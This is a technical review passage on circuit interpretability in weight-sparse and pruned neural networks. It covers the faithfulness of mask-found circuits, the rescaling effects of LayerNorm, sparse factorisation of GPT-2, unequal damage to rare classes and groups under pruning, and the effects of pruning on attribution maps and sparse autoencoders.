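Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison but counted nodes instead. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple English stories and tested them on three tasks. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the tasks, but only two did on the third task, and the difference there was smaller. So sparse training usually reduces the number of nodes in a circuit as well, though how much depends on the task.

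### A circuit that closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. It works as follows:

1. The token that opens the string feeds two neurons in the first MLP layer. One neuron is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Edges from these neurons lead to two residual channels, a "quote detector" and a "quote type" channel.
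3. In a later attention head, one edge carries the quote detector into the head's key, so that the last token attends to the opening mark.
4. Another edge carries the quote type into the head's value.
5. The head adds the copied value to the residual stream at the last token. A positive value favours closing with a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

The head weights each earlier token in proportion to $e^{qk}$, where $k$ is that token's key and $q$ is the last token's query. For example, suppose $q$ is 2, and $k$ is 3 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or 95% of the attention. If the quote type is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.95 or −0.95.

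The query hardly depends on the text. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant throughout the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges in total, 32 of which are irrelevant to this task. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning across all the training text and others don't. They studied only three circuits this closely, and chose ones that looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including the time spent removing useless nodes that the masks had left in.

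### A prediction about long lists

The second of the three circuits decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and predicts a double bracket if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. If this description is right, the model should make mistakes on long nested lists.

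The model made this mistake even with nothing ablated, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment also led the model to predict a double bracket for a list that needed only one. These tests are stronger evidence than ablation because they use the whole model on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

The bracket circuit is also harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The simple description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more edges.

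### Circuits that follow a different rule

The mask search optimizes for low task loss and few nodes, but neither term measures whether the circuit computes its answers in the same way as the model. Earlier researchers had found masks that made even networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks, so Drori tested whether masking could also produce circuits in the sparse story models that the models don't use.

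One test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same words with a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, while the real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger, but 30 nodes is still small for a behaviour the model was never trained to have.

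In other circuits, nodes changed roles. One attention head attends mostly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned pronoun circuit, which works only because its remaining value nodes are close to zero except on names. Another node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. If the two names always have opposite genders, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. Drori trained masks only on opposite-gender pairs, then tested them on same-gender pairs, where the two rules give different answers.

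The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones, so it mostly follows the first rule. Drori trained masks from 100 random starts, and 77 of them reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, which means they followed the second rule. Others behaved more like the full model, although the runs differed only in their random start and the order of the data.

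*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) cites Drori's post for this problem and trains masks to match the model's decisions instead of the correct labels, so correcting the model's mistakes doesn't lower a mask's loss. This wouldn't necessarily have prevented the pronoun failure, since the two rules agree on every sentence that Drori used for training.

### How normalisation helps a small circuit

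Transformers rescale their activations many times, in a step called layer normalisation (LayerNorm). Gao and colleagues use a simple version that divides each activation vector $x$ by its typical size:

$$\hat x=\frac xs,\qquad s=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of channels. Ablating nodes makes $x$ smaller, so $s$ falls and LayerNorm amplifies whatever remains.

Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10, and everything else in the vector has length 30. The right direction then makes up $10/\sqrt{10^2+30^2}$, or 32%, of the vector's length. If a mask keeps only two of these nodes, for a total of 1, and reduces everything else to length 1, the right direction makes up 71%. The circuit has a tenth of the signal but favours the right answer more strongly than the full model. With the full model's $s$, the two nodes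 would produce only 3%.

Drori tested this explanation by running the circuit with values of $s$ saved from the full model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender sentences in a model with 3,072 channels, but worse in one with 1,024. The second result surprised Drori and suggests that rescaling isn't the only problem. Each model's runs shared one set of search settings, so an unlucky choice of settings could also explain the difference.

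Zhang uses a looser rule for vision transformers, dividing by the larger of the full model's $s$ and the circuit's own. Zhang trained circuits under this rule, then tested them with and without it. Agreement between each circuit and its model was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Without the rule, kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 for a model with 90% of its weights pruned. The choice of whether to use the rule can make the pruned model's circuits look smaller than the dense model's. With the rule, Zhang found that pruning after training didn't shrink the circuits. A similar imbalance could distort the 16-fold figure for language models in either direction.

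### Replies and remedies

Drori criticizes only the search for masks, not sparse training itself. Drori's experiments also set ablated nodes to zero, while the original experiments set them to their averages. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits, but Drori concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One researcher replied to Drori's post that averages had generally produced smaller circuits in their experience. It therefore isn't clear how often these failures occur in Gao and colleagues' own circuits.

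Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each discarded node's activation with values it takes on other, randomly chosen text, but they found this much harder to pass in early attempts. They argued that unnatural activations should damage a circuit far more often than they help it. This is reasonable for randomly chosen nodes, but a mask search tries many combinations of nodes and keeps the ones that help.

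The circuit search did not use interchange ablation with paired prompts because, in the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping values between them never changes the name, so the search would miss the part of the circuit that copies it.

In another reply to Drori, a researcher who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler components argued that a search with enough nodes to choose from can ablate important nodes whose errors happen to cancel. The researcher proposed using an adversary, a second optimisation that chooses which of the discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave on in order to maximise the loss. A circuit that needs all the errors to cancel would fail this test. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could break a good circuit by exploiting noise in single inputs.

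In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used adversarial ablation to study a small language model. They report that the ablation seemed important for finding which nodes really contributed to the output, and they think this casts some doubt on circuits found with other methods.

### When does a single weight matter?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim provide other evidence for sparse training that doesn't use learned masks. They ablated weights and, for each one, had a language model propose up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, written as small programs that check nearby tokens.

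A good rule has to pass two checks. Let $L_0$ be the model's normal loss and $L_\varnothing$ its loss with the weight ablated everywhere. The first check, recovery, restores the weight only where the rule $f$ holds. The second, called inverse, restores it only where the rule does not hold:

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

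Suppose the loss is 2.300 normally and 2.310 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.301, recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.309, inverse is 10%. A rule passes if recovery is at least 75% and inverse is at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half of the tokens, because a rule that applied to all of them would have perfect recovery without identifying when the weight matters.

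Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the rules on the text used to write them, then on one new sample, and finally on ten new samples. In the last test, the average score had to be reliably high. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
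| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is therefore much wider on the strictest test. The choice of text sample accounted for about half of the variation in scores between weights in the Pythia model, but only 10% to 15% in the sparse models.

One weight in the sparse Python model matters only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron in the same model responds to numbers. Each of its nine incoming weights has its own rule. For example, one rule covers two-digit numbers and another covers three-digit numbers.

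Weights with a larger effect on the loss were easier to explain. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test. The dense models had very few high-impact weights, so part of the gap may arise because dense models spread their computation across many weights. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the four models.

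A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The rules rarely depended on more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none could express a condition like "inside an open string". A weight that matters only under that condition would fail the test, even if a person could easily explain it.

### The cost of holding weights at zero

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The main reason is that AI chips have special circuits for multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Training also computes a gradient for every weight, including those held at zero. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but don't think sparse models can ever match the efficiency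 of dense ones.

In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. Doubling the number of neurons, for example, halves the average number of edges per neuron and increases the number of possible positions for each edge. Longer training also improves the predictions, but it generally makes the circuits larger.

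The approach has so far worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still lists scaling further without losing interpretability as an open challenge. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a special model as a drawback the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

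### Bridges to a dense model

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use one to explain an ordinary dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention or MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder also sets all but the largest values to zero.

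The training loss penalises errors in these conversions. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of mixed runs, in which one model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge converts the activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers. With $n$ places to switch, there are $2^n$ possible mixtures, so training includes only those with a single switch.

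A researcher can then change one node in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. If the node's value is $a$ on a prompt with a double quotation mark and $a'$ on the same prompt with a single one, the change to the dense activations is

$$\Delta h=\alpha\,(a'-a)\,g$$

where $g$ is the row of the decoder that belongs to the node, rescaled to suit the dense model, and $\alpha$ is a strength between 0 and 1. In a four-layer dense model, changing the quote-type node this way sharply raised the probability of closing the string with a single mark. A second test used a node that indicates whether a line should end in a colon, as a line starting with "while" does. It also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less steeply.

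Gao and colleagues chose both nodes by hand and call the results preliminary. The tests show that the bridge finds a direction in the dense model's activations with the expected effect on the output, but not that the dense model computes this information through the same edges. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, because fully explaining the dense model would take too many resources.

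### Rewriting trained weights as sparse factors

Rewriting the weight matrices of an existing model takes less compute than training a sparse one. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$. This creates a new layer of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from the few inputs with nonzero entries in its column of $A$ and writes to the few outputs with nonzero entries in its row of $B$. A unit with 20 inputs and 20 outputs has 40 edges but contributes to 400 entries of $W$.

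The method runs some text through the model, records the inputs $h$ that reach the matrix, and looks for the factors that best reproduce its outputs:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \text{average of }\|hW-hAB\|^2\quad\text{with at most }K\text{ nonzero entries in }A\text{ and }B$$

The method alternates between improving $A$ and improving $B$, holding the other fixed. To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by a gradient estimate of their effect on the task, keep the top ones and set the rest to their average values. A learned mask can search for errors that cancel, but this ranking can't because it scores each unit separately.

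Sparse factors first replaced a single matrix in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The resulting circuits needed fewer edges than circuits from transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with sparse features. The sparse factors also needed less than 1% of the training text that the transcoders used. Exact factorisations with dense factors also needed more edges than the sparse factors, though partly because each of their units connects to nearly every input and output.

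Then they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch. Each version had about 27 million nonzero weights in these matrices:

| Version | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors after finetuning | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

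Finetuning changed only the nonzero entries, so the number of edges stayed the same. The factors appear to need very little training in this comparison, but the token counts leave out the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The sparse model was also unusually dense for a sparse model, with about a third of its weights nonzero and no limit on activations, so the comparison doesn't cover models as sparse as those of Gao and colleagues.

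The model trained from scratch and the factored model had circuits of similar size for choosing a later year and for matching a pronoun to a name. For indirect object identification and for filling in argument names in Python documentation, ablating the selected units of the model trained from scratch barely reduced performance or even improved it, while the factored model's circuits passed this test.

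The factored model approximates GPT-2, and its outputs can differ from GPT-2's on particular inputs. A different sample of text, starting point or value of $K$ can also produce different units for the same matrix, and therefore a different circuit for the same behaviour.

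## Does a pruned network keep its behaviour and its explanations?

Like the factored copy of GPT-2, a pruned network may match the original in some respects and not in others. "Keeping its behaviour" can mean four different things:

- The pruned network is right as often as the dense model on average.
- It gives the same answer as the dense model on each example.
- It is as accurate as before on every class of object or group of people.
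- It does as well as before on data unlike the training data.

Suppose a dense model classifies 1,000 test images, 100 of which show rare kinds of object:

| Images | Dense model right | Newly wrong | Newly right | Pruned model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 common | 810 (90%) | 20 | 40 | 830 (92%) |
| 100 rare | 70 (70%) | 25 | 5 | 50 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 45 | 45 | 880 (88%) |

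Accuracy is 88% before and after pruning, but at least 90 answers have changed and accuracy on rare objects has fallen by 20 points. These figures don't measure how well either network would do on foggy photographs.

### Why gains and losses cancel

Pruning can correct as many answers as it spoils. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, explain this with the margin, the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.72 when it was right and 0.44 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

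In the 70-billion-parameter version, rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right would lose 3.0 right answers and change 5.3 wrong ones. If each changed wrong answer moved at random to one of the three other options, a third would become right, and the model would gain only 1.8 right answers. But the other options aren't equally likely, and Dutta and colleagues found that the share that becomes right is usually higher than a third. Gains and losses would balance if about 57% of the changed wrong answers became right.

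Those figures come from rounding weights, but pruning gave the same pattern. When Dutta and colleagues pruned the 13-billion-parameter model with Wanda, its accuracy on MMLU barely moved as they removed more weights, but the number of changed answers rose steadily.

A language model makes a choice at every token, so the changes can also be counted token by token. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, did this for 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models. Felicio fed each copy the same text as the dense model and counted how often the two had different most likely next tokens. This share was close to the average total variation, which is half the summed difference between the two sets of probabilities:

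$$\text{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_v|p(v)-q(v)|$$

The typical ratio was 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.05 means that about one token in 20 changes.

KL divergence, the usual measure of faithfulness for circuits, is harder to translate into changed tokens. It grows with the square of a small shift in the probabilities, while the number of changed tokens grows in proportion to the shift. If the shift is 0.1 on each of 100 tokens in one text, and 1 on ten of 100 tokens in another, the average shift is the same, but the average squared shift is ten times as large in the second text. In Felicio's data, ranking two copies by KL gave the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs when the model and text were the same, but in 10.8% of pairs across different models and texts. KL figures are therefore comparable for two circuits on the same task, but may not be comparable across tasks.

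Two pruned networks can diverge equally from the original model and still differ greatly in accuracy. Felicio pruned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model by magnitude and another with Wanda until both had the same KL divergence from the original on a set of maths problems. The two copies also changed nearly the same share of tokens. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

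### Which images a pruned classifier gets wrong

The best-known evidence of uneven damage is from image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of magnitude pruning on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy, relative to the network's overall accuracy, differed significantly between the dense and pruned groups. They also counted the images whose most common label changed between the two groups, out of about 50,000:

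| Weights removed | Accuracy | Affected classes | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Some of these changes are noise. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 would count as affected by chance alone. Rounding weights to 16 bits, which hardly alters a network, still gave 58 affected classes and 2,019 changed images. The table therefore shows little or no damage at 30% pruning, but the counts at 70% and 90% are well above the noise. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain, so fewer classes lost than gained.

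Hooker and colleagues called the changed images "pruning identified exemplars". These images were hard even for the dense networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly. In a study, 85 participants judged that 20% of the changed images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. The changed images also more often showed several objects (59% against 40%) and required telling apart very similar classes (44% against 9%). Some of the measured damage is therefore on images whose correct label is doubtful.

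In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The rate at which the network wrongly called men blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women.

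These are relative increases from low starting rates. The rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.39% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.38% for women. The opposite mistake, missing a blond person, increased more for women (from 19% to about 27%) than for men (from 63% to about 68%). Total errors rose by almost the same proportion for both sexes (24.5% and 24.7%). Hooker and colleagues found a clearer difference when they split the men by age, with total errors rising by 49% for older men and 8% for younger ones. So which group seems to suffer most depends on the kind of error and on whether one compares ratios or percentage points.

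### Why rare examples are at risk

An importance score that averages over all examples gives little weight to an edge that matters for only a few of them. Suppose cutting one edge raises the loss by 1 on 1% of the examples and doesn't change it on the rest, while cutting another raises it by 0.02 on every example. The first cut raises the average loss by 0.01 and the second by 0.02, so the first edge is pruned before the second.

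Earlier theoretical work, which *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarises, traced unequal damage to groups having gradients of different sizes. A short calculation shows how a small group can end up with a large gradient. If 90% of the training examples are common and 10% are rare, the total loss is $0.9L_{\text{common}}+0.1L_{\text{rare}}$. When training without a penalty has converged, the slope of this total is zero for every weight, so

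$$g_{\text{rare}}=-9\,g_{\text{common}}$$

To first order, deleting a weight changes the average loss on rare examples nine times as much as on common ones, and in the opposite direction. The change can raise or lower the loss on rare examples, so pruning affects rare groups more but does not always harm them.

Besides rarity, a text's length and difficulty are risk factors for a changed answer. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search for changed examples in two older kinds of language model, BERT and BiLSTM, using eight pruning methods and 30 training runs for each setting. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, one of the gentlest methods changed BERT's most common answer across runs on 5% of the examples at 50% pruning and on 13% at 90%. In the document-sorting tasks, the changed texts came from both frequent and infrequent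 classes, and on average they were longer and had more difficult words.

Tropeano and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much further on the changed texts than on all texts. This is partly true by definition, because the dense and pruned networks usually give the same answer on an unchanged text, so almost all of the lost accuracy must come from the changed ones. They add that the changed texts include many of the examples with the most influence on training. But they measured influence by how far the model's predictions were from the correct label during training, which is also a measure of difficulty.

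### Recent language and speech models

In 2025 and 2026 several groups tested whether pruning damages larger models unevenly. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* compared random, magnitude and activation-aware pruning on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social stereotypes, and concluded that pruning increases bias. *Less Is More?* (2025) tested three pruning methods on three language models that summarise opinions. Removing more weights could make the summaries less fair even when their measured quality held up, and the pruning method mattered more than the sample text used to score the weights.

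*Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a term to the error that SparseGPT minimises. The term uses pairs of related inputs and affects both which weights the method removes and how it adjusts the rest. On nine language models, it improved scores on BBQ and a similar test without worsening perplexity or task accuracy. Since removing the same number of weights can do less harm, at least some of the bias in a pruned model comes from the choice of which weights to remove.

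*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) removed whole layers from the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Before pruning, Whisper got 27.2% of words wrong for Black speakers and 13.7% for Asian speakers. Removing four layers raised these error rates to 34.3% and 16.3%. The gap between the two groups grew from 13.5 to 18.0 percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed, from 2.0 to 2.1. The gap between age groups narrowed, but only because the group with fewer errors got worse. Most of the inequality was there before pruning, and the overall error rose to 25.2%, so a user would have noticed the damage without comparing groups.

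### Unfamiliar data

A pruned network can match the dense model on ordinary test data because those data resemble the data used to choose which edges to keep. Hooker and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on images with added blur, noise or fog, and on an existing set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. Pruning made the networks more sensitive to both, and heavier pruning increased the effect.

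Text in another language can be unfamiliar data for a language model. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) removed a quarter or half of the experts, the blocks of weights that such models switch on only for some tokens. Using English text to choose which experts to remove made the models worse at Lithuanian. An expert that works mainly on Lithuanian would rarely switch on for English, so it would look useless. *Less Is More?* found that the sample text mattered less than the method, but it compared samples for one kind of task, which probably differ less than two languages do.

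### Sudden collapse

Accuracy often stays nearly level over a long range of pruning and then drops sharply. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (*Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, 2026) studied this drop in two small networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, that recognise handwritten digits or Japanese characters. They removed the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps and finetuned the network after each step. They could remove up to 98% of the edges with little loss of accuracy. On the digits, the fully connected network's accuracy collapsed when less than 1% of its edges remained. On the characters, it collapsed at about 1.2%.

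Besides accuracy, they tracked how evenly the network spread its predictions on the test images across the ten classes, measured by the entropy of that distribution. A working network on balanced data has an entropy near $\log 10$, or 2.30, and a network that calls every image a 3 has an entropy of zero. The measure needs no correct labels, so a user could monitor it on new data. But it would not detect a network that guessed evenly among the ten classes, since that also gives 2.30.

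Pesce and colleagues compare the collapse with percolation, in which a network of randomly placed links suddenly loses its connection from one side to the other once too few links are left. Near such a threshold $p_c$, physicists expect accuracy to follow a power law in the share of remaining edges $p$:

$$A\propto(p-p_c)^{\mu}$$

Estimates of the exponent were broadly consistent, except for the fully connected network on Japanese characters, where the fluctuations were too large for a reliable estimate. The pruning schedule probably makes the drop look more abrupt than it is, because each step removes 0.02% of the original edges however few remain. That is 2% of the remaining edges when 1% of the original edges are left, and 20% when 0.1% are left. All of the collapse below 1% happens in the last 50 of the 5,000 steps.

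Finetuning also matters a great deal. Without it, performance fell early and quickly, and the sharp threshold was no longer clear.

A further experiment randomly swapped the ends of a pruned network's edges, which kept every node's fan-in and fan-out but changed which nodes it was connected to. The rewired networks could still learn, though less well than the original dense model. Networks with the same number of edges placed completely at random couldn't be trained at all. Many different graphs can therefore learn the task, and the number of edges at each node seems to matter as well as their exact destinations. A user who prunes to the smallest graph that still works will stop close to the point of collapse, and results from two small networks can't establish where that point is in a language model.

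### Attribution maps after pruning

An attribution map marks the parts of an image that drove a prediction. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel $A_c$ is a coarse picture of where some visual pattern occurs. It weights each channel by $U_c$, the slope of the class score with respect to that channel, summed over positions, and keeps the positive part:

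$$M=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_cU_cA_c\Big)$$

In 2020 Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, showed that pruning can change these maps even on images that the network still classifies correctly. To prevent this they added a term to the finetuning loss that compares the pruned network's map $M_s$ with the dense model's map $M_t$:

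$$\text{total loss}=\text{prediction loss}+\beta\left\|\frac{M_s}{\|M_s\|}-\frac{M_t}{\|M_t\|}\right\|$$

Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall brightness, so only the pattern counts. The best version was usually one that dropped some channels at random during training, to keep the pruned network from just copying the map's superficial features.

They compared the maps with outlines of the objects that people had drawn. Overlap is the chance that a random point on the object has a higher map value than a random point off it, so 50% would be guessing. The next column shows how often the map's highest point lies on the object, and the last gives the similarity to the dense model's maps, where 1 means the same pattern:

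| Network | Prediction score | Overlap | Peak on object | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, dense | 91.8 | 88.8% | 80.2% | 1 |
| 97% pruned | 87.4 | 84.1% | 75.4% | 0.790 |
| 97% pruned, maps matched | 90.0 | 88.5% | 79.3% | 0.920 |
| ImageNet, dense | 73.4 | 81.6% | 91.9% | 1 |
| 60% pruned | 73.3 | 76.0% | 91.2% | 0.975 |
| 90% pruned | 70.4 | 75.4% | 90.4% | 0.925 |
| 90% pruned, maps matched | 70.5 | 80.6% | 90.9% | 0.939 |

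The ImageNet network with 60% of its weights removed is the clearest case, because its accuracy barely changed while the overlap fell by 5.6 points. On Pascal VOC, the prediction score also fell, although the map scores there include only images that each network got right.

Park and colleagues describe the damage on ImageNet as smaller, and suggest this is because most of its photographs have a single object in the middle. At 90% pruning, the peak left the object in only 1.5% more images, compared with 4.8% on Pascal VOC, and the maps stayed more similar to the originals. But the overlap fell more on ImageNet (6.2 points against 4.7). The two networks were also pruned by different amounts, so the datasets alone may not explain the difference.

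Park and colleagues have some evidence that the matching term changes what the network relies on, rather than only teaching it to produce nice Grad-CAM maps. In a network they compressed by distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one), matching the Grad-CAM maps also moved the peak onto the object more often in maps from three other methods. For one of these methods, the peak fell on the object 64% of the time, up from 53% and close to the large network's 65%.

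### Sharper maps, then noisier ones

Pruning can also improve a map. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In each of several rounds, they removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained the network. Accuracy was 84.2% for the dense network, 85.6% with 30% of the weights removed and 84.0% with 70% removed.

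They made maps in two ways. Vanilla gradients show how much the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients average that slope as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiply the average by the pixel's total change. They measured how concentrated each map was with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal values and close to 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total value. Concentration peaked at about 10% pruning for vanilla gradients and about 20% for integrated gradients.

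A concentrated map can still mark the wrong pixels, so the paper also tested faithfulness with ROAD, which replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with values based on their neighbours and records how fast accuracy drops. For vanilla gradients, faithfulness improved most at 20% pruning. For integrated gradients, it changed little up to 20% and was highest at 50% to 70%.

The maps looked sharpest at 10% to 30% pruning, and background noise returned at 50% and above. The noisier-looking integrated-gradient maps therefore did best on the faithfulness test. A heavily pruned network may depend on scattered parts of the background, in which case a tidy map would be misleading.

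Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They used a program called CRAFT to group image patches that activate the network in similar ways, and looked at the groups for the parachute class. In the dense network, the top groups were mostly coloured canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onwards, the groups increasingly mixed canopies with water, fabric folds and other textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. However, they judged only one class, by eye. Accuracy also varied by up to 2.5 points between pruning levels with no clear trend, so some of the differences may come from the training run rather than the pruning.

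### Sparse autoencoders on a pruned model

Researchers who study language models often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find readable features. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so it would help if one trained on a dense model still worked on the pruned model. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, August 2026) tested whether it does.

Their argument starts from one layer. Pruning changes its weights by $\Delta W$, so for an input $x_{\text{in}}$ the activation moves by $\Delta W x_{\text{in}}$. The "perturbation energy" is the average squared size of this movement:

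$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E\,\|\Delta W x_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

Assume that the SAE's output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. When pruning moves an activation by some distance, the target that the SAE should reproduce moves by that distance, and its output moves by at most $L$ times as much. If $E$ is the SAE's average squared error, the result is

$$\sqrt{E_{\text{pruned}}}\le\sqrt{E_{\text{dense}}}+(1+L)\,\varepsilon$$

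In the earlier example of a node that computes $0.1x_1+x_2$, magnitude pruning cuts the edge that contributes about 10, which gives an energy of about 100, while Wanda cuts the edge that contributes about 1, which gives an energy of about 1. But Wanda ignores correlations between inputs. If two inputs are identical and have size 1, cutting a weight of 0.5 from each changes the node by 1, for an energy of 1, but Wanda counts 0.25 for each cut, or 0.5 in total. SparseGPT takes the correlation into account, so in theory it should do the least damage.

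Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of four language models without retraining and kept the SAEs fixed. The table shows averages over all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The first score compares the model's predictions using the SAE's reconstructed activations with its predictions using the real ones, and 1 is perfect. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The last two scores measure how well deleting features removes a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and whether deleting the features for one topic harms only that topic.

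| Pruning | Predictions | Explained variance | Cue removal | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.987 | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.987 | 0.863 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.986 | 0.847 | 0.230 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning reduced the prediction score by only 2%, but it reduced cue removal by 36% and selectivity by 71%. Someone who checked only the reconstruction would conclude that the SAE still worked, even though editing its features no longer had the expected effect. Even with Wanda, selectivity fell by 27%.

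The energies that Gupte and colleagues measured explain part of this pattern. Magnitude pruning had about twice the energy of the other methods and did the most damage. SparseGPT had slightly less energy than Wanda at every depth, yet Wanda did better on most of the SAE scores. This is possible because the energy sets only an upper bound on the damage, so a method with higher energy can still do less damage. The ordering was also less regular in other models. In Mistral 7B, where SAEs were available for only three layers, magnitude pruning left cue removal unchanged but cut selectivity by more than half.

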